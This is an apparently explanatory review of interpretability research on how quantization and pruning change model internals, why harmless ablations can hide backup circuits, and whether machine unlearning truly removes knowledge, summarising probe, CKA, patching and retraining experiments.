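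- **Direct contributions only.** The heads that detect the repeated name contribute almost nothing directly, so this measurement can't show whether they still work.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also tested a task that depends mainly on MLP layers, in which the model completes a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing the smallest 30% of neurons cut accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing the smallest 30% of heads cut it to 66.1%. A model's score on one circuit therefore doesn't measure its overall condition.

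### Weakened signals and collapsed computation

Quantization has two failure modes of its own. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared 4-bit and 2-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B on factual prompts and checked the main results in three other models. The intact model completed 7,777 facts correctly. The 4-bit version got 2,116 of these wrong, and the 2-bit version got all of them wrong.

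When the 4-bit model got a fact wrong, the right answer was usually still among its top few predictions. The logit lens showed the answer emerging in the middle and late layers, but more weakly than in the intact model. Its MLP outputs had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals. In the 2-bit model, the answer never emerged at any layer, cosine similarity was near zero, and CKA showed almost no shared structure. Few of the 1% of neurons that responded most strongly were the same as in the intact model.

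Zhou and colleagues then copied activations from the intact model into the quantized ones. Copying the activation at the subject's last token in early layers often restored the 4-bit model's correct prediction, so its later layers still worked. It had almost no effect in the 2-bit model. Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits recovered 68% of the 4-bit model's failed facts, and amplifying the prediction at the model's most confident layer raised this to 75%. None of the repairs that avoid retraining worked on the 2-bit model.

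Cosine similarity and CKA clearly separated the two modes, but so did accuracy. They were less useful within the 4-bit model, which still gave wrong answers at a similarity of 0.8. The copying experiment was the most informative because it showed which model could be repaired.

The number of bits alone doesn't determine the mode. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested small models at very low precision and found that some collapsed while others held up at the same nominal precision. It tested only what the models wrote, so its evidence for the two internal modes is indirect.

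### Stable summaries and changed explanations

Coarse summaries of a model's activity can miss damage because they don't track individual parts. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) counted "dead" neurons, whose activations stay close to zero on every input. In the first layer of Phi-2, 21.51% of neurons were dead before 8-bit quantization and 21.52% after it. Yet the quantized model lost 17 points of accuracy in judging whether film reviews were positive.

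Singh and Sajjad also counted the neurons that contributed most to predictions. With 4-bit weights, the number rose from 1,280 to 1,393 in Llama-2-7B and fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. Even an unchanged count would not show that the same neurons were involved. They conclude that quantization causes no drastic change, but these measurements could not have ruled one out.

Explanations of individual predictions can have the opposite problem and change a lot when little else does. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, quantized five image classifiers, none of them transformers. They used LIME, which repeatedly alters parts of an image to estimate which regions matter to a prediction. For EfficientNet-B0, LIME's maps of these regions before and after 8-bit quantization had a correlation of only 0.23, although accuracy had fallen only slightly overall.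 For DenseNet161, the correlation was 0.99.

The changed maps were not clearly worse. Covering the regions that each map marked as important lowered the classifiers' confidence by similar amounts before and after quantization. LIME also relies on random samples, so two runs on the same model can differ. Rabbi and colleagues report comparisons only between different levels of precision, so it is unclear how much of the change came from rounding.

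Language models can also explain their own answers, and an explanation is faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. In one test in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), quantization changed 8.5% of explanations from faithful to unfaithful and 4.7% from unfaithful to faithful. These changes partly cancel in the overall rate of faithful explanations, as they do in overall accuracy when individual answers flip.

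### What a good measurement has to pass

To interpret a measurement, we need to know how much it varies between models that differ only in harmless ways. Duan compared a model with itself and found a correlation of exactly 1. This shows that the software doesn't introduce spurious changes, but not how much a harmless change moves the score. Better baselines would compare the same weights run with different software, a model before and after its residual stream is rotated, and SAEs trained from different seeds.

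If an internal change affects the output, restoring the intact value should restore the output, as it did in the 4-bit model. Correlation is weaker evidence. Rababah and colleagues relate drift in the attention weights to changed answers at precisions from 8 bits down to 2, but coarser rounding would increase both even if the answers changed because of damage to other weights. A restoration test can also mislead if later parts of the model have already compensated for the damage.

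Researchers can test a measurement by damaging a model in graded, known amounts and checking that the measurement tracks the damage. The calibrated losses in the Pythia experiments on model size offer one such scale. A frozen SAE's reconstruction error fails this test in the pruned GPT-2 models. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka increased the share of pruned neurons from 30% to 70%, perplexity rose from 75 to 18,934, but the SAE's error at layer 1 fell from 156 to 79. In the model with the reversed circuit, the error at layer 6 was 0.67, lower than the intact model's 0.80.

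These measurements differ in how much computation and preparation they need. Cosine similarity and CKA require only one run of each model over a set of texts. Fisher information also requires gradients. Storing every SAE feature for Duan's 500,000 Gemma tokens would take about 33 gigabytes at 4 bytes per value, but Duan avoided this by keeping only a few running sums for each feature. Training an SAE takes more resources, but engineers can skip it if a public one exists. Retained contribution by class of head is quick to compute once someone has mapped the circuit, but nobody has done that for most abilities. Engineers can therefore use the quick scores to find layers that have changed a lot, and save the causal tests for the abilities they most need to preserve.

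## Does a harmless ablation show that a component is not needed?

No, a harmless ablation shows only that the rest of the model can produce nearly the same output without the component under the conditions tested. The component may be idle, or it may share its work with another component that is still in place.

### What researchers ask of a circuit

A circuit consists of components and the edges between them, which are the connections through which one component reads what another has written. Researchers judge circuits by several criteria:

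- **Faithful:** the circuit on its own performs the task about as well as the full model.
- **Sufficient:** the circuit is enough to produce the behavior. Researchers often test this by measuring faithfulness.
- **Necessary:** without the circuit, the behavior disappears.
- **Complete:** the circuit includes everything the model can use for the task, including spare parts.
- **Minimal:** the circuit contains nothing it could do without.

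Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model, then checking whether both changed in the same way. A circuit has too many possible subsets of components to check them all, and a small sample can mislead. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a simpler test. If a circuit is complete, removing it should ruin the model's performance.

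Miller and colleagues distinguish four tests that use an original input and a corrupted one, such as an IOI sentence with three unrelated names:

| Input | Intervention | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Corrupt the circuit | The behavior disappears |
| Original | Corrupt everything else | The behavior remains |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behavior returns |
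| Corrupted | Restore everything else | The behavior stays absent |

A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail another. The reason is easiest to see with two components.

### Two components, three relations

Suppose components A and B together add 2 to the correct answer's logit. In the OR case, either one alone adds the full 2. In the AND case, they add nothing unless both are present. In the additive case, each adds 1 regardless of the other. The last column shows the interaction, which is the drop in the logit from removing both components minus the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

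| Relation | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 − (0 + 0) = +2 |
| AND | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 − (2 + 2) = −2 |
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 |

With OR, single ablations score both components at zero, although the behavior depends entirely on the pair.

If the experimenter instead starts with both components corrupted and restores one, the full 2 logits return with OR, 1 logit returns in the additive case, and nothing returns with AND. Both experiments therefore reveal additive relations, but only corrupting a clean run reveals AND, and only restoring a corrupted run reveals OR.

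Many automated searches corrupt edges one at a time and leave an edge corrupted if the output hardly changes. If either edge A or edge B is enough to produce the output, corrupting A first has no effect, so the search discards A. Corrupting B then lowers the output, so the search keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients at the original input can miss both edges, because a small change to either one doesn't affect the output.

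Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit can differ from the smallest complete one, using their simpler sense of completeness. If a model has one relation of each kind, each with two inputs, the smallest faithful circuit contains five of the six inputs and omits one input to the OR. The smallest complete circuit also contains five, but it omits one input to the AND, because removing the other is enough to break the AND. Someone can therefore leave out a backup when trying to reproduce a behavior, but not when trying to remove that behavior.

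Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of search on GPT-2 small and classified edges by which search found them. On the IOI task, removing one edge from an OR group had little effect, while removing one from an AND group did about as much damage as removing two. The OR groups mostly joined heads with the same function, and the AND groups joined heads with different functions.

They also combined the two searches. The combined circuits were about as faithful as circuits of the same size from the usual search, but removing them from the model did more damage. The classification is reliable only when both searches return a similar number of edges, because otherwise some additive edges are misclassified as AND or OR.

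These relations are idealizations, because real components respond by degrees, as the dosing experiments showed. They also leave out erasure, in which a later part cancels an earlier one. Removing the earlier part then changes nothing, as with OR, but removing the later part raises the output, which distinguishes erasure from OR.

### Removing the known heads first

The name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small behave much like an OR pair. When Gong and colleagues removed all eleven heads together, the model lost 1.30 logits. The losses from the separate removals added up to 0.67, so the interaction was +0.63.

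Their method, conditional co-ablation, looks for such backups when an analyst already knows the main components. It removes those components and then ranks the remaining heads by

score = E(effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone) − E(effect of removing it from the intact model)

E measures how much a removal changes the next-token logits overall. It is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.95 and "John" 0.05, and removing a head lowers only Mary's logit, by 2. Then E is 0.95 × 0.05 × 2², or 0.19. A head's score is the increase in its E once the main heads are gone. A perfect backup whose E rises from 0 to 0.19 therefore scores 0.19, while a head with the same effect in both conditions scores 0, however important it is.

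Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads, 8 of which are documented backups. They judged the ranking by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking heads by single ablations gave an AUC of 0.60, and conditional co-ablation gave 0.94.

A ranking with a high AUC can still give a poor shortlist when few of the candidates are backups. Only four of the top eight heads were documented backups, and only six of the top 20 were.

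Most of the improvement comes from the subtraction. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave an AUC of 0.76, because heads that mattered before the removal still ranked high. The size of the improvement also depends on the replacement value. The main results use zero ablation. With mean ablation, removing single heads gave an AUC of 0.75 and the new method gave 0.97.

The comparison favors the new method in one respect, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by knocking out the same name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set of five heads using only measurements from the intact model. On that set, single ablation scored 0.44 and conditional co-ablation scored 0.98.

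Some measurements of the intact model do nearly as well. Ranking heads by how closely their output size varied with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93. This is consistent with the proof about dormant backups, which covers only scores that treat each component separately.

### Do the selected heads carry the repair?

With the name movers removed, Gong and colleagues held the top eight heads at the outputs they had in the intact model, as they had done with the documented backups. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads instead.

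A large drop in this test doesn't prove that the heads are backups. Eight heads chosen by a gradient method caused a drop of 1.36 logits, although none was a documented backup. Another ranking, based on changes in direct contribution, caused a drop of 1.62 logits, and its top eight repeatedly included the copy-suppression head 10.7. Holding that head at its intact output would keep it lowering the correct name's logit, which probably explains part of the drop.

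Two further tests gave mixed results. Adding the top eight heads to the circuit roughly halved the gap between the circuit's and the full model's responses to losing the name movers, from 0.47 to 0.24 logits. Gong and colleagues also removed the eight heads together with the name movers and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The correct name's lead differed between the two by an average of 0.99 logits, compared with 1.24 for random heads. By this measure, the eight heads matched the backups only modestly better than random heads did, though Gong and colleagues call the match close.

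The eight documented backups probably don't account for all of the repair. After the name movers were removed, the direct contribution of all the other heads rose by a net 1.17 logits, slightly more than the backups' contribution did. Some of this increase presumably comes from weaker copy suppression.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across 12 tests on four kinds of heads, the correlation between the ranking and the repair each head carried was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the selected heads along with the main induction heads did more damage than removing random heads along with them. But a gradient method applied to the intact model did about as well on average.

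### The cost of searching larger groups

Conditional co-ablation runs the prompts through the model about twice for each candidate head, or 283 times in total for the 141 heads. The method took about 6 seconds on one GPU for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 1,024 heads.

Without a known starting point, the number of head combinations quickly becomes too large to test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 3.8 trillion groups of eight. The method avoids this search only because the analyst supplies the main heads. The list can be incomplete, since removing just one name mover still gave an AUC of 0.94. Including wrong heads hurts the results more, and adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

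### Redundancy varies between models

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They showed the models objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what color the object usually is. In each model, they identified a small group of attention heads that help it answer from stored knowledge ("red") instead of from the picture ("blue"). They then zeroed these heads, individually and together, on images where the model had answered correctly.

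| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Images tested | 212 | 121 |
| Answers flipped by removing the whole group | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Answers flipped by the most influential single head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Share of group flips that no single head could cause | 85.5% | 35.3% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, removing the group of heads flipped about 145 answers, and about 124 of those could not be flipped by removing any single head. In PaliGemma 3B, the figures were about 116 and 41. Testing heads one at a time would therefore have missed most of the effect in Qwen-VL and about a third of it in PaliGemma.

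These figures don't show that Qwen-VL has more backup heads, because purely additive heads can produce the same result when we only count whether the answer flips. If an answer leads by 3 logits and four heads each supply 1, removing one leaves a lead of 2, and removing all four reverses the answer. Lietzow and colleagues found that single ablations reduced the answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits even when the effect was spread over many heads, which suggests at least some simple addition. The Qwen-VL group also has more than twice as many heads, so each should matter less.

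### A search that found no backup

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for a backup circuit and found none. They studied how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like a storm. Their score was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

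In GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, researchers used gradients to rank edges and kept the smallest circuit that was at least 85% faithful. They then removed that circuit and repeated the search on what was left. The best new circuit recovered less than 0.05% of the original effect in every model.

The removed circuits were large (3,188 to 42,230 edges), so they may have contained the backups too. Punzo and colleagues therefore also removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges. The best circuit they could then find recovered 1.6% to 5.6% of the effect, depending on the model. Removing any other set of 20 edges that they tried left at least 58%, so the damage was specific to the highest-ranked edges.

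This is good evidence that the rest of the network can't replace those 20 edges as a group. It is weaker evidence about whether individual later steps have backups. One of the highest-ranked edges carries the input into the first MLP layer, where the models already separate the two kinds of verb. Corrupting that edge gives later components information about the wrong verb. A backup for a later step could not correct this, just as a backup name mover could not copy "Mary" if an experimenter had replaced the name in the sentence.

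The search method may also miss some redundancy. If two backups can each do the whole job, a gradient method may give both a low score, for the reason Chen and colleagues describe. Punzo and colleagues don't rule out a backup that is spread over many edges or that appears only with different data or another measure.

### How the test changes the circuit

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind every ablation test of a circuit:

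- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to change
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

The seven earlier studies they compared all differed from one another in at least one of these choices.

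For the IOI circuit, these choices could push the faithfulness score above 100% or below 0%. Even the order of averaging matters. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 logits on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's leads on the same sentences are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the average leads gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, so the average can be good even when the circuit behaves differently from the model on many sentences.

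The replacement value can determine whether a component counts as necessary. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer built from a program, so its true computation is known. The model calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy and so has no effect, even though the model needs the edge.

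Both results are correct, because the two methods test different things. In the IOI task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to those who want it to include only the choice between names.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

If a search can keep either side of an OR, repeated searches should produce different circuits for the same behavior. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models saw a sequence of words, some unrelated words and then the start of the sequence again, and had to copy the word that came next in the original sequence. The researchers used five word sets, four from different frequency bands and one mixed control, and ran the search three times for each model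 and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

The models seem to copy rare and common words in the same way, although the circuits for them contained different edges. Edges found with only one frequency band also helped with the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also supported this. Searches within a single band also found different edges, so much of the difference comes from the search itself.

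To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for answering from memory. The tests found the difference in the six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components. On the copying task, the tests could have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. The tests also did not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

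The results also depended on whether a test kept whole components or individual edges. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, even edges the search rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. But Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scored higher when they tested edges instead of whole components.

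An edge's absence from one discovered circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. This gives a more stable circuit but could still drop interchangeable backups if each appears in only a minority of runs.

### What an analyst may conclude

If ablating a component has no effect, an analyst can conclude that the model's score did not depend on that component while everything else was in place, for those inputs and that replacement value. A quick next step is to restore the component in a corrupted run, which can reveal that it is one of two components that can each do the job alone. If the component makes a large direct contribution but removing it has no effect, something else must be offsetting the loss. The analyst should also measure the logit difference instead of accuracy,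 and try zero ablation if the component might supply a constant.

If ablating several components together lowers the score much more than the separate ablations do in total, that is evidence of redundancy, provided that the score is continuous and random groups of the same size don't show a similar excess. It doesn't show which component backs up which. If the joint ablation is also harmless, a component outside the group may still be a backup.

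If a search for backups finds none, the conclusion that a component is not needed applies only to the parts removed, the data used and the kinds of backup the search could find. That conclusion is better supported if the same search finds backups where they are known to exist, such as in the IOI circuit.

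## When a model stops answering after unlearning, is the knowledge gone?

Unlearning may have removed the knowledge, or it may have changed only the last step that turns it into an answer. Output scores look the same in both cases. Unlearning can also damage other abilities without lowering the scores that developers check. Tests of the model's internals can reveal both remaining knowledge and hidden damage, but they can mislead unless researchers compare the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the data.

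### What unlearning promises

Developers split the training data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. Unlearning aims to match the retrained reference, a model trained on the retain set alone. Retraining is the surest way to forget, but it is slow. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) removed 100 of the 1,000 classes that an image classifier had learned from ImageNet. Retraining took 4,667 minutes, while the fastest unlearning methods took 25 to 35.

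Evaluators usually report three scores:

- **Forget accuracy** is accuracy on the forget set. The target is 0% if the model should forget a whole class. If it should forget a few customers' records, the target is higher, because a retrained model would still classify many of them correctly, as it does new customers' records.
- **Retain accuracy** is accuracy on the data the model should keep.
- **Membership inference** measures how well an attacker can tell from the outputs whether an item was in the training data.

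For language models, building the reference is sometimes practical. *PreUnlearn* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of benchmark. In TOFU and MUSE, researchers fine-tune a model on known texts and then try to make it forget some of them, so they can build a reference by repeating the fine-tuning without those texts. In WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge, the model learned the material during its original training, so a true reference would require repeating that training.

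### Reading a class the model no longer names

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They then froze each model's last-layer features and trained a linear probe on them, using labeled images from all ten classes.

| Model | How it forgets | Output accuracy, forgotten class | Probe accuracy, forgotten class | Output accuracy, other classes |
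|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Random labels | Trains on wrong labels for the class | 0% | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| SalUn | Does the same, but changes only the most relevant weights | 0% | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| UNSIR | Trains on disruptive noise, then repairs the model | 0.5% | 85.3% | 91.8% |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy to disagree with the original on the class | 0% | 74.8% | 91.4% |
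| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the class and lowers it on the rest | 0% | 67.1% | 92.9% |
| SVD | Removes directions from the features | 0% | 61.8% | 92.0% |
| Retrained reference | Never sees the class | 0% | 77.4% | 94.7% |

The probe reaches 77% even on the retrained reference, which was never trained on images of airplanes. Features that a model learns from ships, trucks and birds can also help separate airplanes from everything else, and the probe learns the class from labeled images. Being able to read the class from a model therefore doesn't prove that the model has retained knowledge of it. For random labels and SalUn, which reach 92%, the evidence of retained knowledge is the gap of about 15 points over the reference.

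SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD fall below the reference, so this test gives no sign that they left knowledge of the class in the model. But when Gao and colleagues removed three classes instead of one, every method left those classes more readable than they were in the reference.

The control matters even more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With one class removed, the probe identified that class more accurately in the retrained model (85%) than in the original (75%). After unlearning with random labels, its accuracy was 79%, which looks like complete retention compared with the original but no retention compared with the retrained model. These figures are noisy because one class has only 100 test images. With ten classes removed, the usual order returned, with 76% for the original, 72% for random labels and 61% for the retrained model.

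### How a final layer can hide a class

In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class cluster around their average, and the final layer's weights for that class point toward the same average. Gao and colleagues found that unlearning left the clusters largely in place. The weights for the retained classes still pointed toward their averages, but the weights for the forgotten class no longer did.

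They also proved that an idealized version of this must happen if the features stay fixed and training raises the loss on the class. If μ is the average feature of the forgotten class, its weights become

w = −(1 − γ) × μ

where γ is between 0 and 1. If μ has length 1 and γ is 0.4, the class's score on its own images is −0.6. The weights now point in exactly the opposite direction to the features, which gives a cosine similarity of −1, the lowest possible. When the class with the highest cosine wins, the forgotten class always loses.

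The researchers then updated only the final layer. With random labels, the model scored 0% on the forgotten class and 93.4% on the others, slightly better than when the whole model was updated. Its features were identical to the original model's, so good scores on both sets don't show whether the features have changed.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes another way to hide a signal, using a small model whose input features are known. Some output units return zero unless their score passes a threshold. Suppose the score is 2 when a feature is present and 0.5 when it is absent, and unlearning subtracts 3 from both. Both outputs are then zero, but adding the 3 back restores the difference. The study does not show that unlearning in language models works this way.

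Gao and colleagues fixed the final layer's weights for each class to that class's average feature, to stop the layer from turning away. With UNSIR, probe accuracy on the forgotten class then fell to 31%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 92%. With random labels, the model barely forgot the class and still classified 81% of its examples correctly. When one CIFAR-10 class was removed, two of the paper's five methods left more information that a probe could read than retraining did, although the paper describes this approach as consistently leaving less.

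A probe score far below the reference isn't clearly a success either. If a probe identifies airplanes much less accurately than it would in a model never trained on them, unlearning has probably also disrupted features the model would normally learn from other classes.

### Comparing the features with retrained models

Comparing a model's features directly with the reference model's avoids training a probe. Kim and colleagues did this for their 100 ImageNet classes using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two models' features are. On images of household and office objects, the original model scored 0.90 against the reference. Pseudo-labeling, which relabels each forgotten image with the most likely remaining class, cut accuracy on the forgotten classes from 79% to 1% but raised the score only to 0.92. All the methods left features closer to the original model's than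 to the reference's.

Three methods did change the features drastically, with similarities of 0.10 or less, but they also mostly broke the model, cutting its retain accuracy from 80% to between 11% and 20%.

A single retrained reference model can't show how much retrained models differ from each other. *Erased, but Not Gone* therefore compares ten CIFAR-10 classifiers retrained from different random starts. On images of the forgotten class, pairs of these models had CKA scores between 0.78 and 0.84. The paper treats this as the normal range and checks it with another retrained model.

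| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | CKA with retrained models, forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.58 |
| Another retrained model | 0% | 98.7% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.52 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.60 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.09 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.63 |

SCRUB's output scores are nearly perfect, yet its features are further from the retrained models' than the original model's are. POUR-P comes closest of these four. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) designed it in *POUR* to remove the part of each feature that lies along the forgotten class's direction. For example, if that direction is the first axis, the feature (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). A second version trains the feature extractor to produce such features itself. It also scored 0.63, well short of the normal range.

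Features outside the range show that a model differs from a retrained one, but not that it has kept knowledge of the forgotten class. To test for that knowledge, the researchers trained each model further on five images from the class and counted the passes over the data (epochs) until accuracy on that class reached 90%. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 epochs. SSD needed only 25 to 35 and kept more of its accuracy on other classes, so it had probably retained something useful. Amnesiac, whose features were the least like a retrained model's, did not recover in any of three runs.

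After unlearning with SCRUB, accuracy on the forgotten class recovered in 4 or 5 epochs, but accuracy on the other classes was then 0%. A model that gave every image the forgotten label would get the same scores, so fast recovery is weak evidence that the knowledge remained unless the model is also still accurate on the other classes.

### Very small residuals

Erasure requests often concern individual records instead of whole classes. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) tested the removal of individual records from small networks trained on ten tabular datasets, such as records of bank customers and patients. It used four unlearning methods to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the training records, giving 12 conditions. On average, all four methods passed the usual output tests.

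For each record, Cosma and Finke measured the cosine similarity between its features in the unlearned and retrained models. Their main score is

gap = average similarity of forgotten records − median similarity of retained records

A gap of zero means the forgotten records match the reference as well as the retained ones do. The gap was negative in all 12 conditions and statistically significant in 10.

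The gaps were tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047, and comparing an average with a median can create a gap of this size. For example, if the similarities in both groups are 0.999, 0.999, 0.999, 0.999 and 0.989, the average is 0.997 and the median is 0.999, so the gap is −0.002 even though the groups are identical. When Cosma and Finke used the average for both groups, the number of significant conditions in a simpler test fell from 12 to 3, and five gaps changed sign. They report that pairs of retrained models can reach a gap of zero, which partly answers this objection. They also found no way to exploit the residuals in a classifier that reveals only its outputs.

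RULER includes a second score that needs no retrained model. It measures how similar each forgotten record is to its closest match among the retained records, then ranks that similarity against the same measurement for retained records. A rank of 0.5 is typical. In a network trained to classify faces by gender, the photographs of people chosen for removal had average ranks of 0.73 to 0.94 before unlearning, and no method brought them to 0.5. SCRUB overshot to 0.24 when 1% of the photographs were removed. But in the tabular experiments, retrained and unlearned models had similar ranks, so a rank far from 0.5 may reflect the data rather than what the model has memorized.

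### Can the output layer still use the information?

A new probe can read information in a model even when that information has no effect on the model's answers. In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) tested for this difference in image classifiers with unwanted associations, such as one between small dogs and indoor scenes. A classifier that relies on the background does badly on small dogs outdoors and big dogs indoors.

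For each kind of dog, the test finds the direction in the features that separates indoor from outdoor images. It then triples each image's component along that direction and passes the result to the model's original output layer. If the old errors return, the output layer can still use the association.

Within each kind of dog, probes could read the background about 95% of the time both before and after treatment, so they could not distinguish the methods, but the restoration test could. An adapted version of SalUn had raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 33% to 68%. The restoration test lowered that accuracy by 44 points, compared with only 2 points for a model retrained on balanced data.

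Lu and Ji suggest reading the two tests together:

| | Little effect when amplified | Old errors return when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe can't read it** | Possible deletion | The probe may have missed it |
| **Probe can read it** | Present, but cut off from the output | Suppressed and restorable |

Amplifying random directions had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because an image usually has only a small component along a random direction. A stricter control amplified the direction that separates small dogs from big ones. Accuracy fell about as much as in the main experiment, but errors that matched the background did not increase. An increase in those errors is therefore better evidence of a restored association than a drop in accuracy.

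Passing the test doesn't prove that the knowledge was deleted. When the researchers retrained only the output layer of one vulnerable model, the drop shrank from 36 points to about 4, while the features stayed the same. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related test for forgotten classes. It uses sparse autoencoder features to find what the model knew about a class, and strengthens those features while the model runs.

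### Internal traces in language models

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that on the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks, substantial information about the material to be forgotten could still be read from inside language models, even when output scores suggested that unlearning had worked. The paper also proves that a model's output stage can be almost completely insensitive to a direction while the information along it stays intact, much like the turned-away weights in image classifiers.

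*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scores a model's internal access to the forgotten knowledge. A reference model trained only on the retained data scores 0, and the original model scores 1. Of 398 unlearned language models, 85% scored above the reference, and the median was 0.69. Models with similar output scores varied widely in internal access.

This measure agreed fairly well with a separate test that copies activations between models (a rank correlation of −0.72 with the depth of deletion). But it was a poor guide to individual items, with an AUC of 0.555 compared with 0.5 for guessing.

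Using an internal test to train a model is riskier than using it only to measure the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes training the model against a probe until the probe can no longer extract the information. This training could change the information into a form that this probe can't extract, instead of removing it. A fair evaluation therefore needs probes and recovery tests that weren't used in training.

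### When brief retraining brings the knowledge back

Xu and colleagues used brief retraining to distinguish suppressed knowledge from lost knowledge. They mainly studied Yi-6B, which they made forget scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen2.5-7B, which they made forget mainly mathematics problems. They ran further checks on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

The six main methods came from three families: gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set; negative preference optimization, which penalizes outputs that match that set; and random labeling, which trains the model on wrong answers. Some versions included a term to protect the retained data. After unlearning, the researchers briefly fine-tuned each model on the forget set itself, similar retained data or unrelated text, using no more data than the forget set contained.

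They sorted the results by whether retraining restored the forgotten material and whether unlearning had damaged everything else:

| | Other abilities mostly survive | Other abilities collapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Retraining restores the forgotten material** | Usual after one request | Common after many requests with moderate settings |
| **Retraining does not restore it** | The goal, which one method seemed to reach | Common after many requests with aggressive settings |

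After a single request, one version of gradient ascent cut Yi-6B's forget accuracy from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%. Brief retraining restored it to about 77%. CKA between the original and unlearned models was close to 1 in every layer.

Deletion requests often arrive one after another, so the researchers also made 100 requests in sequence. The table shows the results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B at three learning rates. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

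| Learning rate | Forget / retain accuracy after unlearning | Forget / retain accuracy after brief retraining | Drift before retraining | Drift after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% / 14.4% | 80.8% / 65.2% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% / 6.2% | 80.0% / 65.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0% / 0% | 2.1% / 1.8% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

The researchers measured drift as how far each layer's average activation moved along the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most, averaged over all layers. The accuracy scores after unlearning suggest a ruined model at all three rates, but two of the models recovered fully.

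These models differed internally from the one that did not recover in three ways. Their drift was much smaller before retraining, and their CKA and the pattern of Fisher information across their weights either stayed close to their earlier state or returned to it. In the ruined model, the changes persisted. But the learning rate alone would have predicted the same outcome in this comparison. Drift would be a more convincing predictor if it separated models with the same settings.

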